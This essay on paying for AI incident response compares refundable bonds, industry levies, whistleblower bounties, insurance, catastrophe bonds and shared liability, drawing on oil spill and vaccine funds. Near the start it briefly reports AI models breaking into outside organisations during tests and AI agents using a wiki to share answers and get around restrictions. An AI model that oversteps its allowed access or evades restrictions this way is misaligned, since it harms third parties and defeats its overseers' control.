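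Anthropic's test incidents had a similar mixture of causes. Xinhua reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models with internet access. The models had been told they were in a simulation without it. The organisations they got into had weak passwords and other common security flaws. Anthropic publicly took full responsibility, but in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, it had called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the letter in a list of the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. If one description of an incident cost a company $1 billion and the other cost nothing,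 the company would argue much harder for the second.

### Who would find out

Anyone can pick up a can and claim 20p for it, but proving that an AI model caused harm usually takes records that only the developer or its customer has, and somebody who can interpret them. Victims may not know there is anything to claim for. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure learned about the intrusions from Anthropic.

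Outsiders sometimes discover incidents, mainly when the evidence is public. In September 2026, a group called Nightingale Collective reported finding about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Muncaster reports that the agents had used the site to share answers and get around restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the group published its findings, but it seems to have known for months, according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

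Governments now require developers to report the worst incidents themselves:

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk |
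| European Union's AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

An Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Under the EU's code, a developer has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, rights or property. Fuller reports follow.

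These duties would give a bond regulator much of the information it needs, but they leave two gaps. First, the American laws cover very little short of a disaster. In New York, a theft of model parameters or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Probably none of Anthropic's four test incidents would have qualified. Second, according to OpenAI, as quoted by Muncaster, the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident.

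Victims may also never see the reports. As Bot Mutiny points out, New York exempts these reports from its public records law, and California has a similar exemption. The exemptions make sense, because a report might describe a flaw that others could exploit. But a hospital can't claim on a bond for an incident it has never heard of. A bond law would need to require the regulator to tell the people affected, even if it told nobody else.

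### The motive to hide an incident

A bond could discourage developers from reporting incidents. If reporting an incident would forfeit a $1 billion bond, a developer with an even chance of keeping it secret would expect to save about $500 million by not reporting it. The RAISE Act's fine for a first violation, at most $1 million, would hardly affect that decision.

The remedy is to make hiding an incident cost much more than reporting it. Suppose an incident does $200 million of harm. A developer that reports it promptly forfeits $200 million, and one that hides it forfeits the whole $1 billion if anyone finds out. Let q be the probability that someone does. A developer that cares only about money will report the incident if:

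q × $1,000 million > $200 million

That is true whenever q is above 20%. If the developer forfeited $200 million in either case, hiding the incident would always look cheaper, apart from the fine. The rule works less well for larger incidents. If the harm is $900 million, the developer will stay quiet unless it thinks discovery is more than 90% likely. Lawmakers could respond with larger fines, or with criminal penalties for the executives who decide to hide it.

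A developer can also avoid learning of incidents by not looking for them. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so they never start for a developer that doesn't search its logs. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a search it began after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. It had no bond at stake, and its lawyers would probably have been less keen to review 141,000 transcripts if any one of them could have cost the company $1 billion. A bond law would therefore have to require regular searches and specify what they cover.

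Near misses should cost the developer nothing. American aviation has long worked this way. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the violation did not involve an accident or a crime. This way, regulators learn about far more mistakes than they could discover themselves.

### Paying people to report harm

Employees are the people most likely to know about a hidden incident. S.B. 53 protects some of them from retaliation and lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't pay people for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million.

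If an AI regulator paid a whistleblower 10% of a forfeited $1 billion bond, the $100 million reward would overcome most people's reluctance to lose their job. A reward that large might also tempt an employee who noticed a dangerous fault to wait until it had caused a catastrophe, because reporting the fault early would earn little or nothing. The regulator could discourage this by paying well for early warnings and refusing to reward anyone who had withheld evidence.

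The developer could also outbid the regulator by paying the employee to stay silent. The employee would give up $100 million but save the developer up to $1 billion, so both would gain from a secret payment between those amounts. Such a deal would probably be illegal, but a developer hiding an incident is already breaking the law.

The economist Robin Hanson's proposal for fine-insured bounties would largely remove a developer's temptation to pay witnesses to stay silent. The first person to prove an offence in court would receive the whole fine, and everybody would need insurance that covers any fine they might have to pay. A witness would probably want at least as much as the fine to stay silent, so the developer would gain nothing by paying. For AI developers, a bond could replace some of the insurance.

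The fine also has to account for offences that nobody proves. If an incident does $100 million of harm and bounty hunters can prove one such incident in four, the fine should be $400 million, so that the developer pays an average of $100 million per incident. By the same calculation, $1 billion of harm would require a fine of $4 billion, four times the bond. Money paid to the bounty hunter can't go to the victims, so the developer would have to pay for the harm on top of the fine. A smaller reward, such as the SEC's, leaves more for victims but makes it easier for the developer to buy the bounty hunter's silence.

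Large payments attract false claims. A fraudster who brings bottles across a state line makes a few cents on each, and a machine can reject most fakes in a second. Someone who claims that an AI agent ruined their business might ask for $1 million and produce convincing forged chat logs. Competitors would also have a motive to make accusations, and a person could provoke an agent into harming a friend who would then share the payout.

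Comparing each claim with the developer's logs would expose many forgeries, provided the developer had not altered the logs. The regulator could also refuse to pay anyone who helped cause the harm, and charge a small filing fee that it refunds to honest claimants. A large fee would keep out fraudsters, but it would also keep out victims without savings.

The regulator would still have to check the claims. If 20,000 people filed claims in a year and a first check cost $2,000 per claim, the regulator would spend $40 million before paying any victim. It would spend most of that even if nearly all the claims were false and the developers were entitled to get their bonds back.

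## Paying for monitoring and incident response

Even if every developer gets its bond back, somebody still has to pay for checking claims, monitoring, and emergency response.

### What a response involves

Suppose a developer updates a hosted model one Friday evening, and over the weekend AI agents that run on it delete unpaid invoices at 2,000 small firms. The response might go like this:

1. Somebody detects the problem. The developer may see a jump in deletions in its logs, or a bookkeeper may phone the accounting software company on Monday morning.
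2. Engineers do triage. They work out whether the complaints have a single cause, how fast the harm is spreading and what to do first.
3. The developer restricts or withdraws the model. It could stop agents from deleting records, or bring back last week's version.
4. Somebody warns the 2,000 firms. The developer may not know who they are, because its own customer is the software company.
5. Investigators find out why the agents deleted the invoices and whether other customers have the same problem, which can take weeks.
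6. The firms recover their invoices from backups or rebuild them from old emails. If each needs $5,000 of outside help, this costs $10 million.

For the third step, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out options for developers, though it covers only hosted models. Developers can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, ban high-risk uses or shut the model down. A shutdown can do harm if customers depend on the model, for example in an emergency service, so the paper suggests arranging substitutes in advance and letting approved safety-critical customers keep their access.

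In 2023 these were only recommendations. California's S.B. 53 now requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and several governments have set deadlines for reporting them. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for incident response teams' standards and equipment to cover AI. When Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos in June 2026, it used one of the most drastic options on the 2023 list. Neither the reporting laws nor the Action Plan created a fund to pay for repairs.

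### Who does the work now

| Step | Who does most of it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, and sometimes victims or outside researchers | Each pays its own costs |
| Triage | The developer | The developer |
| Restriction or withdrawal | The developer, or its cloud host | The developer, in lost sales, and customers who lose the service |
| Warning | The developer, its business customers and cyber security agencies | The companies and taxpayers |
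| Investigation | The developer, plus regulators or police in serious cases | The developer and taxpayers |
| Repair | The people and organisations affected | They do, unless they win compensation |

The biggest gap is in the last row. The developer has its own reasons to fix its model, but the 2,000 firms would each have to pay $5,000 and might not get it back.

Withdrawing a model can cost more than all the other steps together. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $186 million a day, so switching off all its models for a week could cost it about $1.3 billion in revenue. If a public fund covered lost sales, developers would be quicker to withdraw a dangerous model. But the money would go to the company whose product caused the incident, and one withdrawal could empty the fund.

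Government AI institutes mostly test models and do research, and their budgets are small. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Published figures for its budget differ. Congress allocated it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a letter to congressional leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). NIST (2026) gives a figure of $11.0 million, with a planned increase to $28.0 million in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million. The UK's AI Security Institute has had more, about £66 million a year as of 2025.

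If CAISI also had to handle emergencies, even $28 million would pay for only two full responses like the one to the invoice incident, leaving nothing for testing.

New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act. No budget for it appears to be public, but the largest developers will have to cover the state's costs through the levy described earlier. A bill in committee since May, Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), would have an office in the same department set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. If that work fell under the same levy, developers would pay more as the office's duties grew and lawmakers would not need to find new money, but the levy still wouldn't pay for repairs such as restoring an invoice.

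### Why the money has to come first

An oil spill in Louisiana shows what happens when the company responsible can't pay. On 22 August 2025, a Smitty's Supply lubricant plant exploded in Roseland, and millions of gallons of oil and chemicals ran into nearby ponds and the Tangipahoa River. The company pulled out of the response "due to financial limitations", according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2025), which took charge on 24 August. Over the next two months, crews recovered more than 11 million gallons of liquid waste.

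When federal and state regulators sued the company that autumn, the agency had spent about $62 million and expected to spend $79 million, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *Smitty’s Sued Over Explosion and Pollution Claims*. Smitty's had contributed nothing at that point. A private firefighting contractor was also suing it for more than $6 million in unpaid bills. (A contractor with that experience might well ask for payment in advance next time.)

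Smitty's later took over the cleanup of its own site and agreed to pay some of the government's costs. But Muller (2026) reports in *Damage, questions linger a year after Smitty’s Supply disaster* that the regulators were still trying to settle their lawsuit a year after the explosion. The oil had travelled nearly 47 miles downstream, so the cleanup could not have waited for a settlement.

A developer that stood to lose a $1 billion bond would have a strong reason to contest the loss for years, and a fair procedure has to allow that. Proposals to recover money after the harm face the same delay. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, suggests making AI developers repay public money spent on recovering from harms such as cyberattacks, modeled on a Vermont law that charges oil companies and other large emitters for damage from climate change. Frazier expects companies to contest Vermont's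 bills for months or years, and notes that it is hard to work out each company's share. A law like this could repay a state for its spending on an emergency, but the state would have to pay for the response first.

### How the United States pays for oil spills

The EPA could start work within two days because the money already existed. Some of it came from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress created in 1986 and put into operation after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989.

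The Coast Guard runs the fund and gives officials access to it at any hour. Its staff first check that oil has reached American waters or seriously threatens to, but they don't have to know who spilled it. The official in charge at the scene can then hire contractors and must record what they cost. The Coast Guard bills the polluter afterwards, according to its *About Spill Response Funding*. The bill usually leaves out the cost of discovering the spill and deciding whether it needs a response.

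| Feature of the oil fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance in September 2025 | $10.25 billion |
| Levy on oil companies | 9 cents a barrel until the end of 2025, nothing since |
| Emergency money each year without a vote in Congress | $50 million, plus advances of up to $100 million |
| Most it can spend on one incident | $1.5 billion, including up to $750 million for damage to natural resources |

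The fund's balance is much larger than the sum officials can spend quickly. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* describes $50 million a year in emergency money and the power to advance another $100 million. Congress has to approve most other spending, apart from some payments to people with claims. OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*, a record of federal spending approvals, shows a $75 million advance for the Smitty's cleanup and a later $45 million for cleanups across the country. With the usual $50 million, that makes $170 million in one fiscal year, more than the supposed limit of $150 million. The entries don't explain the difference. The Smitty's accident, at one plant in a town of 1,100 people, needed more than a normal year's emergency money.

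#### A levy that keeps expiring

The per-barrel levy raised most of the fund's money, but Congress has let it lapse three times. It expired at the end of 1994 and did not return until 2006, when the balance was down to $485 million. It lapsed again throughout 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*, 2025). The latest lapse began on 31 December 2025. Oil companies still pay 18 cents a barrel, but that money goes to a separate fund for hazardous waste sites (IRS, *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration*, 2026).

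The oil fund can operate without the levy for now. The levy raised $332 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the White House (2026) expected it to raise nothing in 2027. But the fund earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than it spent. It also receives $76 million a year until 2031 from a penalty for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. A new AI fund would lack these other sources of income, so an early lapse in its levy could leave it unable to pay its staff.

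The fund also pays about $45 million a year towards the Coast Guard's operations, equipment and research, whether or not there has been a large spill.

#### Getting the money back

The Coast Guard recovers only about $7 million to $14 million a year from polluters, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. In nearly half of spills, officials can't identify the source or a responsible party. The law also limits what many polluters owe, and many facilities on land are abandoned or uninsured. If the government recovered nothing for the $79 million Smitty's cleanup, the loss would equal at least five years of normal recoveries.

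Ships are less of a problem because their owners must prove in advance that somebody can pay. With a few exceptions, a ship of more than 300 gross tons needs a certificate to use American waters. The owner can rely on an insurer, a surety, another company's guarantee or its own finances. For the last option, the federal rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, define net worth as the owner's assets in the United States minus its liabilities anywhere in the world, so a building in Singapore, which American officials would struggle to seize, doesn't count.

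The required amount depends on the ship's size and type. For a large double-hulled oil tanker, the liability limit set in 2023 was $2,500 per gross ton, or $150 million for a 60,000-ton ship. The government and others can claim the money directly from the guarantor.

Offshore oil facilities need similar proof, but onshore plants like Smitty's don't. At Smitty's, the fund paid for the emergency response and then had to pursue a company that said it was short of money. A bond would have given the Coast Guard a guarantor to bill, though it would not have made the response faster.

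The fund has never had to cover a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. BP and the other companies responsible paid about $67 billion, mostly directly, so the fund's per-incident spending limit hardly mattered. If a small company had caused the same spill, even today's entire fund would have covered less than a sixth of that amount.

### A tax on each vaccine dose

The United States also uses a levy to compensate people injured by routine vaccines. The tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. If an injury is on an official list and appeared within the listed time after vaccination, the claimant doesn't normally have to prove that the vaccine caused it. No claimant has to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Even so, claims often take two years or more.

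A tax on each vaccine dose can pay for compensation, but it would do little for the first week of an emergency. It also gives manufacturers almost no reason to be careful, because they owe the same tax on a safe dose as on a harmful one and the law protects them from most lawsuits, so other rules have to keep vaccines safe.

A list of recognised injuries would be hard to write for AI. With vaccines, medical records show who received which one and when, and doctors know roughly what a severe allergic reaction looks like. But a firm that loses its invoices may not know that an AI agent was involved.

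Charging per unit would be easier to copy. If people use a model 10 billion times a year, as in the earlier example, a levy of 0.4 cents per use would raise $40 million a year. The developer would only have to count the uses, whereas a refundable deposit would require it to check each one.

### What a $1 billion bond would bring in

If a developer posts a $1 billion cash bond and has a 2% chance each year of forfeiting all of it, the fund would receive an average of $20 million a year. But it would have an 82% chance of receiving nothing in the first ten years, and it could easily wait 34 years for its first payment. Even with five such developers, the fund would receive nothing in nine years out of ten.

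The average is also misleading because a developer forfeits $1 billion only after something terrible has happened, when the victims need the money. If a fund had already promised that money to its permanent staff, it would have to dismiss them or leave the victims unpaid. Michigan's cleanup fund, which depends on unclaimed bottle deposits, at least gets some money every year.

The fund could keep the interest on the bond instead. At 4%, this would be $40 million a year. Using the earlier assumption that the developer's investors expect 10%, here is what each arrangement would cost:

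| Arrangement | Fund's income in a year without a forfeit | Yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bond, and the developer keeps the interest | Nothing | $60 million |
| Bond, and the fund keeps the interest | $40 million | $100 million |
| Levy of $40 million, with no bond | $40 million | $40 million |
| Bond, and the developer keeps the interest but pays the levy | $40 million | $100 million |

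If the only aim is to raise $40 million, a levy is much the cheapest method for a developer that is short of cash. (For a rich developer the difference may be small.)

If lawmakers want a bond for other reasons, though, adding a levy costs the developer the same as taking the interest on the bond. The levy is still better for the fund because interest rates can fall. At 1%, the interest would bring in only $10 million, and Western Australia had to postpone work on old mines when its pool earned less interest. A levy also works if a surety guarantees the bond and there is no cash to earn interest.

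A levy must therefore fund monitoring and other steady work. A bond is justified only if it makes developers more careful and ensures that whoever pays for an emergency can recover the money.

### A levy for the fund and a bond for recovery

These two jobs suggest a two-part design. All frontier developers would pay a levy into a response fund, which would cover monitoring and the first weeks of any emergency. Each developer would also post a refundable bond that scales with its models' capabilities, up to $1 billion for the most dangerous. The fund would bill the developer responsible for an incident, and the bond would guarantee payment. The amounts below are illustrative.

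If a fund paid for incident response, nobody would need to spend a developer's bond before a tribunal had heard the developer's side, so a false alarm would not cost an innocent developer its bond.

#### Custody

The levy should go into a trust account that the government can use only for AI incidents. An independent trustee or a surety should hold each bond, and the tribunal that decides on forfeiture should have a separate budget, so that nobody who judges a developer gains from finding fault with it.

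#### Spending authority

A duty officer, on call day and night, could commit up to $5 million once there was good evidence that an AI system was causing serious harm or was about to. The fund's director could raise this to $50 million, and a small board could approve up to $300 million for one incident. Anything more would need a vote in the legislature.

The duty officer wouldn't have to know whose model was responsible. The money could pay for triage, warnings, investigation and repair by outsiders, but not for compensation or a developer's lost sales. The fund should pay contractors directly where it can, since firms are less likely to make false claims if they receive a technician's help instead of money.

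#### Billing

The fund would bill the developer for everything except the first assessment. The oil fund usually makes the same exception, but the exception is more useful here because a developer that reported a false alarm would owe nothing.

If the developer didn't pay within 60 days, the trustee would move the disputed sum from the bond into escrow until the tribunal ruled. Once the bond had paid out, the developer would have 90 days to restore it or stop offering its most capable models. This rule would not affect an open-weight model people had already downloaded, but it could stop the developer from releasing another one.

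#### Refilling the fund

The levy should adjust automatically and have no expiry date, so that it can't lapse as the oil levy did. Let S be the yearly cost of steady work, T the reserve that the fund aims for and B its balance. All the developers together would pay:

Yearly levy = S + (T − B) / 5

Suppose steady work costs $80 million a year and the target reserve is $600 million. An empty fund would need a levy of $200 million in its first year, an average of $40 million from each of five developers. After five years the reserve would be about $400 million, leaving aside interest and emergencies. Once the reserve was full, the levy would fall to $80 million a year, an average of $16 million per developer.

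Revenue is a poor basis for setting a bond, but it would be a reasonable basis for dividing the levy among developers, because the levy is meant to raise money. The developer of a free open-weight model might then pay almost nothing into a fund that would have to respond to accidents involving that model. The oil fund has a similar gap, because it has to pay for spills of oil-sands crude even though the levy never applied to that oil. A minimum levy on any developer with a dangerous model would narrow the gap in the AI fund.

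Developers could fairly object that a careful company pays the same levy as a careless one with the same revenue. The bond is meant to correct this, so lawmakers shouldn't replace it with the levy, as Western Australia largely did with its mining bonds.

### One small incident and one very large one

#### Two thousand missing invoices

In the invoice incident, the duty officer would hear about the problem on Monday morning and commit $1 million to assess it. By then the developer might already have brought back the old version of the model. The director would approve $1 million to trace and warn the firms and $10 million to restore their records. Technicians could start that week.

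The fund would then bill the developer for $11 million. A company with Anthropic's revenue takes in that much in about an hour and a half, so it would probably pay, and the fund would not have to draw on the bond. If the accounting software company was at fault, the developer could try to recover the money from it.

Suppose instead that the developer was a start-up that went bankrupt the following month. Without a bond, the fund would have to claim alongside the other creditors, and the remaining developers would make up the loss through the levy. With a $1 billion bond, the fund would get its $11 million, leaving $989 million for other claims. The bond is most useful in this case, though a start-up would have found one that large hard to get.

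The gym incident, in which someone lost a place on a waiting list, would be too small for any of this. The gym, its customer and perhaps the developer's complaints department would handle it.

#### An attack on hospitals

Suppose attackers download an open-weight model and use it to break into software that thousands of American hospitals rely on. The developer can't withdraw the model. Engineers have to close the flaw at one hospital after another while staff work on paper. The response costs $150 million a month for six months, or $900 million, and the harm comes to $20 billion. The developer has a $1 billion surety bond and few other assets.

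At that rate, the duty officer's $5 million would last one day and the director's $50 million about ten days, so the board would have to meet in the first week. The board's $300 million would last two months, which gives the legislature time to vote on the rest. If the reserve was full when the attack began, its other $300 million would pay for two more months. The last $300 million would have to come from a government loan, which the levy would repay.

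The tribunal might take three years to decide that the developer should forfeit its bond. The law would need to specify in advance who gets the money. The same question has come up in Louisiana, where a lawyer for an environmental group told States Newsroom that the government's claims could leave little for residents. If the fund were paid first, it would take $900 million and leave $100 million for everybody else, while paying the victims first would mean the other developers had to cover the whole cost of the response.

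An even split would be a reasonable compromise when the bond is too small to repay the fund and compensate the victims in full. The fund would get back $500 million and remain $400 million short. The victims would share the other $500 million, or 2.5 cents for every dollar of harm.

Before the bond money arrived, the levy would rise to $260 million a year under the formula, because the reserve would be gone and there would be a $300 million loan to repay. If the fifth developer had closed, the other four would pay an average of $65 million each instead of $16 million. A leading developer could easily afford that but would resent paying for a competitor's free model, and smaller developers might not survive the increase. The government could spread the repayment over ten years instead of five, but the fund would still be short of money if a second attack happened during that time.

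## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and shared liability as alternatives

In the last section's example, the attack on hospitals did $20 billion of harm, and the developer's bond covered $1 billion of it. Insurers, investors, competing developers or the state might cover more. Some of these arrangements could also replace the bond, so they should be judged by the same four tests as the bond: whether they provide money quickly after an accident, make a careless developer pay more than a careful one, cover very large losses, and avoid costing too much in years when nothing happens.

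### When insurance makes accidents less likely

A company with insurance has less to lose from an accident, so it has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it as a surety does, for example by inspecting companies and charging careless ones more. Trout describes the conditions under which insurance makes accidents rarer overall.

Insurance can only help if companies would otherwise be too careless. Customers already punish many faults by switching to a competitor, as they will if a coding agent keeps deleting their files. People who never bought the product can't switch, so Trout sees the most room for improvement in accidents that hurt outsiders, particularly rare catastrophes that a young company's founders may not have thought hard about.

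The insurer also needs a reason to work on preventing accidents. An insurer with thousands of small policies usually finds it cheaper to set a standard price and wait for claims. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. Specialists also do better than generalists. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells liability cover to US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and sets premiums partly on what it finds. No competitor can wait for it to make a plant safer and then win the plant's business with a lower price. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their customers, have the strongest motive, because the customers keep whatever the insurer saves by preventing accidents.

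An insurer can also cut its losses by helping its customers win lawsuits, which doesn't prevent any harm. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff on insurers that hire lawyers who bury damaging information. These tactics work less well if a company owes damages whether or not it was careless, so Trout favours clear and strict liability rules.

Insurers have a mixed record on catastrophes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers, whose models included pandemics, did fairly well, while property insurers that had overlooked lockdowns lost heavily. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet claims on American cyber policies came to only about 32% of premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that cyber insurers had allowed for big attacks, but it may instead be that other insurers paid. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under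 its property insurance, from insurers that had not intended to cover cyberattacks.

### AI cover in 2026

Insurers now want to avoid a similar surprise with AI. Many business policies never mentioned AI, so they might cover harm an AI system causes. According to Trout, brokers in late 2025 still expected existing policies to cover most of the AI mishaps seen so far. Trout warned that this would change if AI exclusions became common.

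Insurers have started to exclude generative AI from their policies. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August. No "admitted" product, meaning one sold under state insurance regulators' normal approval rules, was available to replace the lost cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by September thousands of general liability policies carried a standard exclusion from ISO, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. Those policies probably still cover only a small share of American businesses. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, finds that the exclusions are spreading to policies for professional mistakes, and says that most clients haven't checked their cover.

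Some British insurers are rewriting their main commercial policies to cover AI explicitly, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports this claim and also a figure that standard cyber security controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest, but if the figure is roughly right, AI insurers would need to require different precautions from those cyber insurers can insist on, such as a second login step. Nobody has tested a list of such AI precautions for long.

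Lyons (2026) expects in *Arising Out of AI?* that the exclusions will also lead to disputes, because businesses now use AI for many tasks, including writing marketing copy and screening job applicants. If a chatbot drafts a brochure, an employee edits it and a competitor sues over one sentence, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about whether the claim arose from AI.

Most of this affects businesses that use AI more than the companies that develop it. It still matters for a bond, because a developer that pays victims first would want to recover money from a careless business customer, and that customer may no longer have insurance that covers the claim.

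Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before the new exclusions. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An attack that shut down thousands of hospitals might well count as an infrastructure failure.

### Making developers buy a lot of insurance

Trout would require the few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each and no exclusions for things like biological weapons or infrastructure failure. Requiring many companies to carry small, general policies would do much less, because insurers would exclude the worst risks and wait for claims on the rest.

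Nobody sells a $2 billion policy. Insurers told Trout that they might insure a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, whereas cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects them to refuse to insure much more than $500 million. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know more about the risks than any insurer. But it would start with very little money. If five developers each paid $150 million a year, it would need almost three years without a claim to collect enough for one $2 billion payout. Until then it would depend on reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or on its members' promises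 to pay more.

The law would also have to ban "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their own parent company. With a captive, the parent company and its subsidiary still bear their own losses, and no outsider has a reason to inspect them. American coal companies that guaranteed their own cleanup had much the same arrangement.

At the quoted prices, $1 billion of insurance would cost $60 million to $100 million a year, the same as a cash bond would cost a developer that is short of money. Lawmakers could also combine the two by making the bond the deductible. The developer would cover the first $1 billion of losses and the insurer the next $2 billion, so the developer would still have a strong reason to be careful.

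Even together, insurers can cover only so much. Trout finds that the largest single liability and property policies are in the low billions, and that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total. The hospital attack would use up all of that cover.

### Catastrophe bonds

Financial markets have more money than insurers, and catastrophe bonds already use some of it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers proposes a version for AI in which investors, rather than the developer, put up the money, and a separate legal entity holds it in safe assets unless a defined catastrophe happens.

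The developer's yearly payment has to cover the investors' average loss and reward them for taking a risk that nobody understands well:

Yearly payment = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

The AI Frontiers proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Existing catastrophe bonds have risk multiples of roughly 2 to 5, and the multiples are higher for unfamiliar risks, so the proposal uses 4 to 6 for AI. The developers' annual payment then comes to 10% to 14% of the sum covered. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would buy about $350 million of cover at 14%, or $500 million at 10%.

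With an expected loss of 2%, the bonds would pay out an average of $7 million to $10 million a year, so developers would be paying five to seven times the expected damage. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same rates, that would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year, and the bonds still wouldn't cover the hospital attack.

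The main attraction of catastrophe bonds is that they can pay out quickly, at least when the trigger is measurable, because nobody has to wait for a developer or an insurer to raise the money.

#### Whether the careless would pay more

Investors in a catastrophe bond bear the loss after an accident, so the developer's incentive to be safe has to come from the price it pays for cover. AI Frontiers proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices, and a surcharge for developers that score badly. Suppose the safest developer pays 10% a year on $100 million of cover and the most reckless pays 14%. The safest developer then saves $4 million a year, which would not pay for much safety testing. A developer that stood to lose its own $100 million bond would save only $2 million a year in expected losses by cutting the annual chance of losing it from 3%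 to 1%. But its incentive would rise in proportion to the real risk, without anyone having to calculate a score.

In a variant known as AI risk bonds, each developer writes its own trigger and investors decide what return to demand. The hope is that investors would demand more if the trigger were vague or the developer secretive. They may do so for vague triggers, but they would accept a lower return on a bond with a very narrow trigger, because they lose money only when the trigger is met. A developer could therefore cut its costs by defining a catastrophe so strictly that hardly anything qualified. The victims, who want a broad trigger, have no say in the sale. If lawmakers relied on such bonds, they would have to write the triggers themselves.

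#### Losses that arrive with a crash

A hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market, which is one reason investors like catastrophe bonds. But an AI catastrophe would probably make shares in AI companies fall sharply, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. Investors would lose their money on the bond while their other investments were also losing value, so they would either avoid these bonds or want an even higher return.

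AI Frontiers suggests that investors in catastrophe bonds could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Some hedge funds would, but such bets lose money when shares rise, and the developer would end up paying for them through a higher return on the bond. AI Frontiers also argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, since it could mean the risk is higher than developers and regulators assumed. It could also mean that investors did not know how large the risk was.

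A developer that had promised to pay for damage would also find it hard to raise money in the week of a crash. Cash that a regulator already holds in government debt avoids this problem, whether it came from investors or the developer.

### Making competitors pay

The rest of the industry is another source of money. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the remainder. American states already do something similar with insurance companies. If one becomes insolvent, the others contribute to a guaranty fund that pays the insolvent company's customers.

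If a developer with $3 billion causes the $20 billion hospital attack, it pays everything it has and its competitors owe the remaining $17 billion. A formula divides this among them according to how risky each one is, based on factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. A competitor with 40% of their combined risk would owe $6.8 billion, and one with 10% would owe $1.7 billion.

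Friedman's best argument is that developers would monitor each other. They understand each other's work better than any regulator does, and under this rule they would lose money if a competitor took foolish risks. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law if they needed one. They would also have a new reason to share safety tools. A developer that invents a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model may now gain little if others copy it, but it would want them to if it had to help pay for their accidents.

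The rule does less to discipline the developer that causes the accident, because that developer would lose everything it has even without the rule. Friedman's formula also mostly measures size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe just as much, because its computing power, models and revenue would not change. Competitors may be the best-qualified inspectors, but they are also the ones a developer least wants in its laboratory.

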